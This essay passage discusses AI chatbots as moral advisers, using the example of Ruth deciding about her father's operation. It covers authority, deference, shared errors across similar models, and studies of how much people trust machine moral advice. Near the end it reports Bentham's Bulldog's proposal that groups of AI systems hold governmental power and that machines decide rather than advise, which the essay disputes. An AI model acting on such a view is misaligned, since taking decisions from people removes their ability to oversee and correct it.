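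Sparrow also makes an argument about authority. He accepts that a machine can supply facts or explain an ethical theory, but he thinks the most valuable moral advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice, and that its force depends partly on that person's life. If Ruth's neighbour once refused an operation for her own mother, Ruth can see in the neighbour's face whether she is at peace with that decision. A chatbot could produce the same words as the neighbour without ever having had anything to lose. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow (2025) connects this problem with responsibility, since we can't hold a machine morally responsible for what it tells us.

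This is a strong reason not to trust a machine, in the sense of trust that involves good will or commitment, but a weaker reason not to rely on one. The neighbour's experience makes her advice more moving and sometimes better informed, but it may also make her want Ruth to choose as she did. If a machine had an excellent record on questions like Ruth's, it would be odd to ignore its answer because it lacked the experience of having a mother.

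Ruth could also use the machine without deferring to it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish deferring to an adviser from being inspired by one. You depend on a friend's honesty if he tells you it is raining, but not if he points at the window and you see the rain yourself. They worry that people who defer to machines on moral questions will lose the skill of answering them, and they favour advisers that ask questions instead of giving verdicts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg consider such worries overblown, but nobody has followed users for long enough to find out whether they lose the skill.

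An adviser that only suggests what to consider needs much less trust. If it asks Ruth whether her father ever talked about how he wanted to die, the question is useful even if the program is biased, because she answers from her own memory. Bias could still do harm by affecting which questions it asks. A program that asked only about his pain, and never about the grandchildren he hoped to see grow up, would push her towards refusal without giving a verdict.

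### One error in millions of conversations

Even if a model makes fewer mistakes than a human adviser, it may repeat the same ones in every conversation. Suppose that a million families a year have to decide about an operation, and that human advisers give bad advice in 15 per cent of cases, with independent errors, while a single model gives bad advice in 10 per cent. If every family asks the model, 100,000 will get bad advice instead of 150,000, so the model is better by this measure.

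The comparison changes if families ask for a second opinion. Two human advisers will both be wrong in only 2.25 per cent of cases (0.15 × 0.15), though when they disagree the family will still have to work out which one is right. If a family asks the same model again, it may just repeat its first answer. More opinions don't reduce an error they all share, as when a whole panel of doctors has the same bias. A shared error is also harder to discover, because no adviser disagrees.

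Widespread use also makes some errors easier to correct, because a developer may be able to fix a model for everyone at once, which nobody can do for doctors. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could give power only to a group of AI systems from different companies, and act only on plans that the leading systems all endorse. This would help if the systems made different mistakes. But companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, and all eight main models in the OMIT study had some omission bias. Agreement between such systems is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people with very different biases, such as a sugar planter and a former slave.

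### How much people trust machine advice

Whether people trust machines is a separate question from whether they should. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies by the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett, with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones, even when both gave the same advice. They trusted either kind of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, such as harming some people for the greater good or putting many strangers before those closer to home. They expected machines to be more utilitarian than humans. Even participants who agreed with a machine's decision thought they would be more likely to disagree with it than with a human in future.

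People often prefer a machine's advice when they don't know its source. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an experiment in which 900 Americans rated advice on fifty dilemmas. The advice came from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times. The raters, who didn't know that some of the advice came from an AI, found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may partly explain its higher ratings.

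In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to sixty dilemmas and everyday problems from thirty people and two early GPT-3.5 models, then asked 153 other people whether they agreed with each answer and who had written it. Participants identified the author correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer one. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, they agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones, though this preference was clear only for the newer model. Overall, however, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of the true author.

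This doesn't prove that the belief caused the disagreement. Participants had to guess the author, so disliking an answer may have led them to guess that a machine wrote it. Myers and Everett's studies are better evidence, because people responded differently to the same advice depending on who gave it.

None of these studies measures whether the advice deserved trust. Raters can prefer a well-written answer that is wrong, and distrust of machines may be sensible even if people can't explain it. But one common reason for distrust, the expectation that a machine would sacrifice the few for the many, may be mistaken. The models Garcia and colleagues tested were no more utilitarian than the human participants, and in the most personal dilemmas the newer model was less so.

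Dentella and colleagues warn that people also tend to rely too much on automated tools, and that the confident tone of chatbots discourages them from questioning the answers. Removing the "AI" label would therefore be a poor way to overcome distrust, since it would make good and bad advice equally persuasive. It would be more useful to tell Ruth how often the model had given contradictory answers to questions like hers, and what it had overlooked.

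Bentham's Bulldog predicts that most people would ignore machines that told them the suffering of wild animals was a grave moral problem, and concludes that machines should have the power to decide, not just advise. That would follow only if we already had good grounds for thinking the machines were right. Someone who already trusts a machine will think people are stubborn for rejecting its advice, whether the advice is sound or mistaken.
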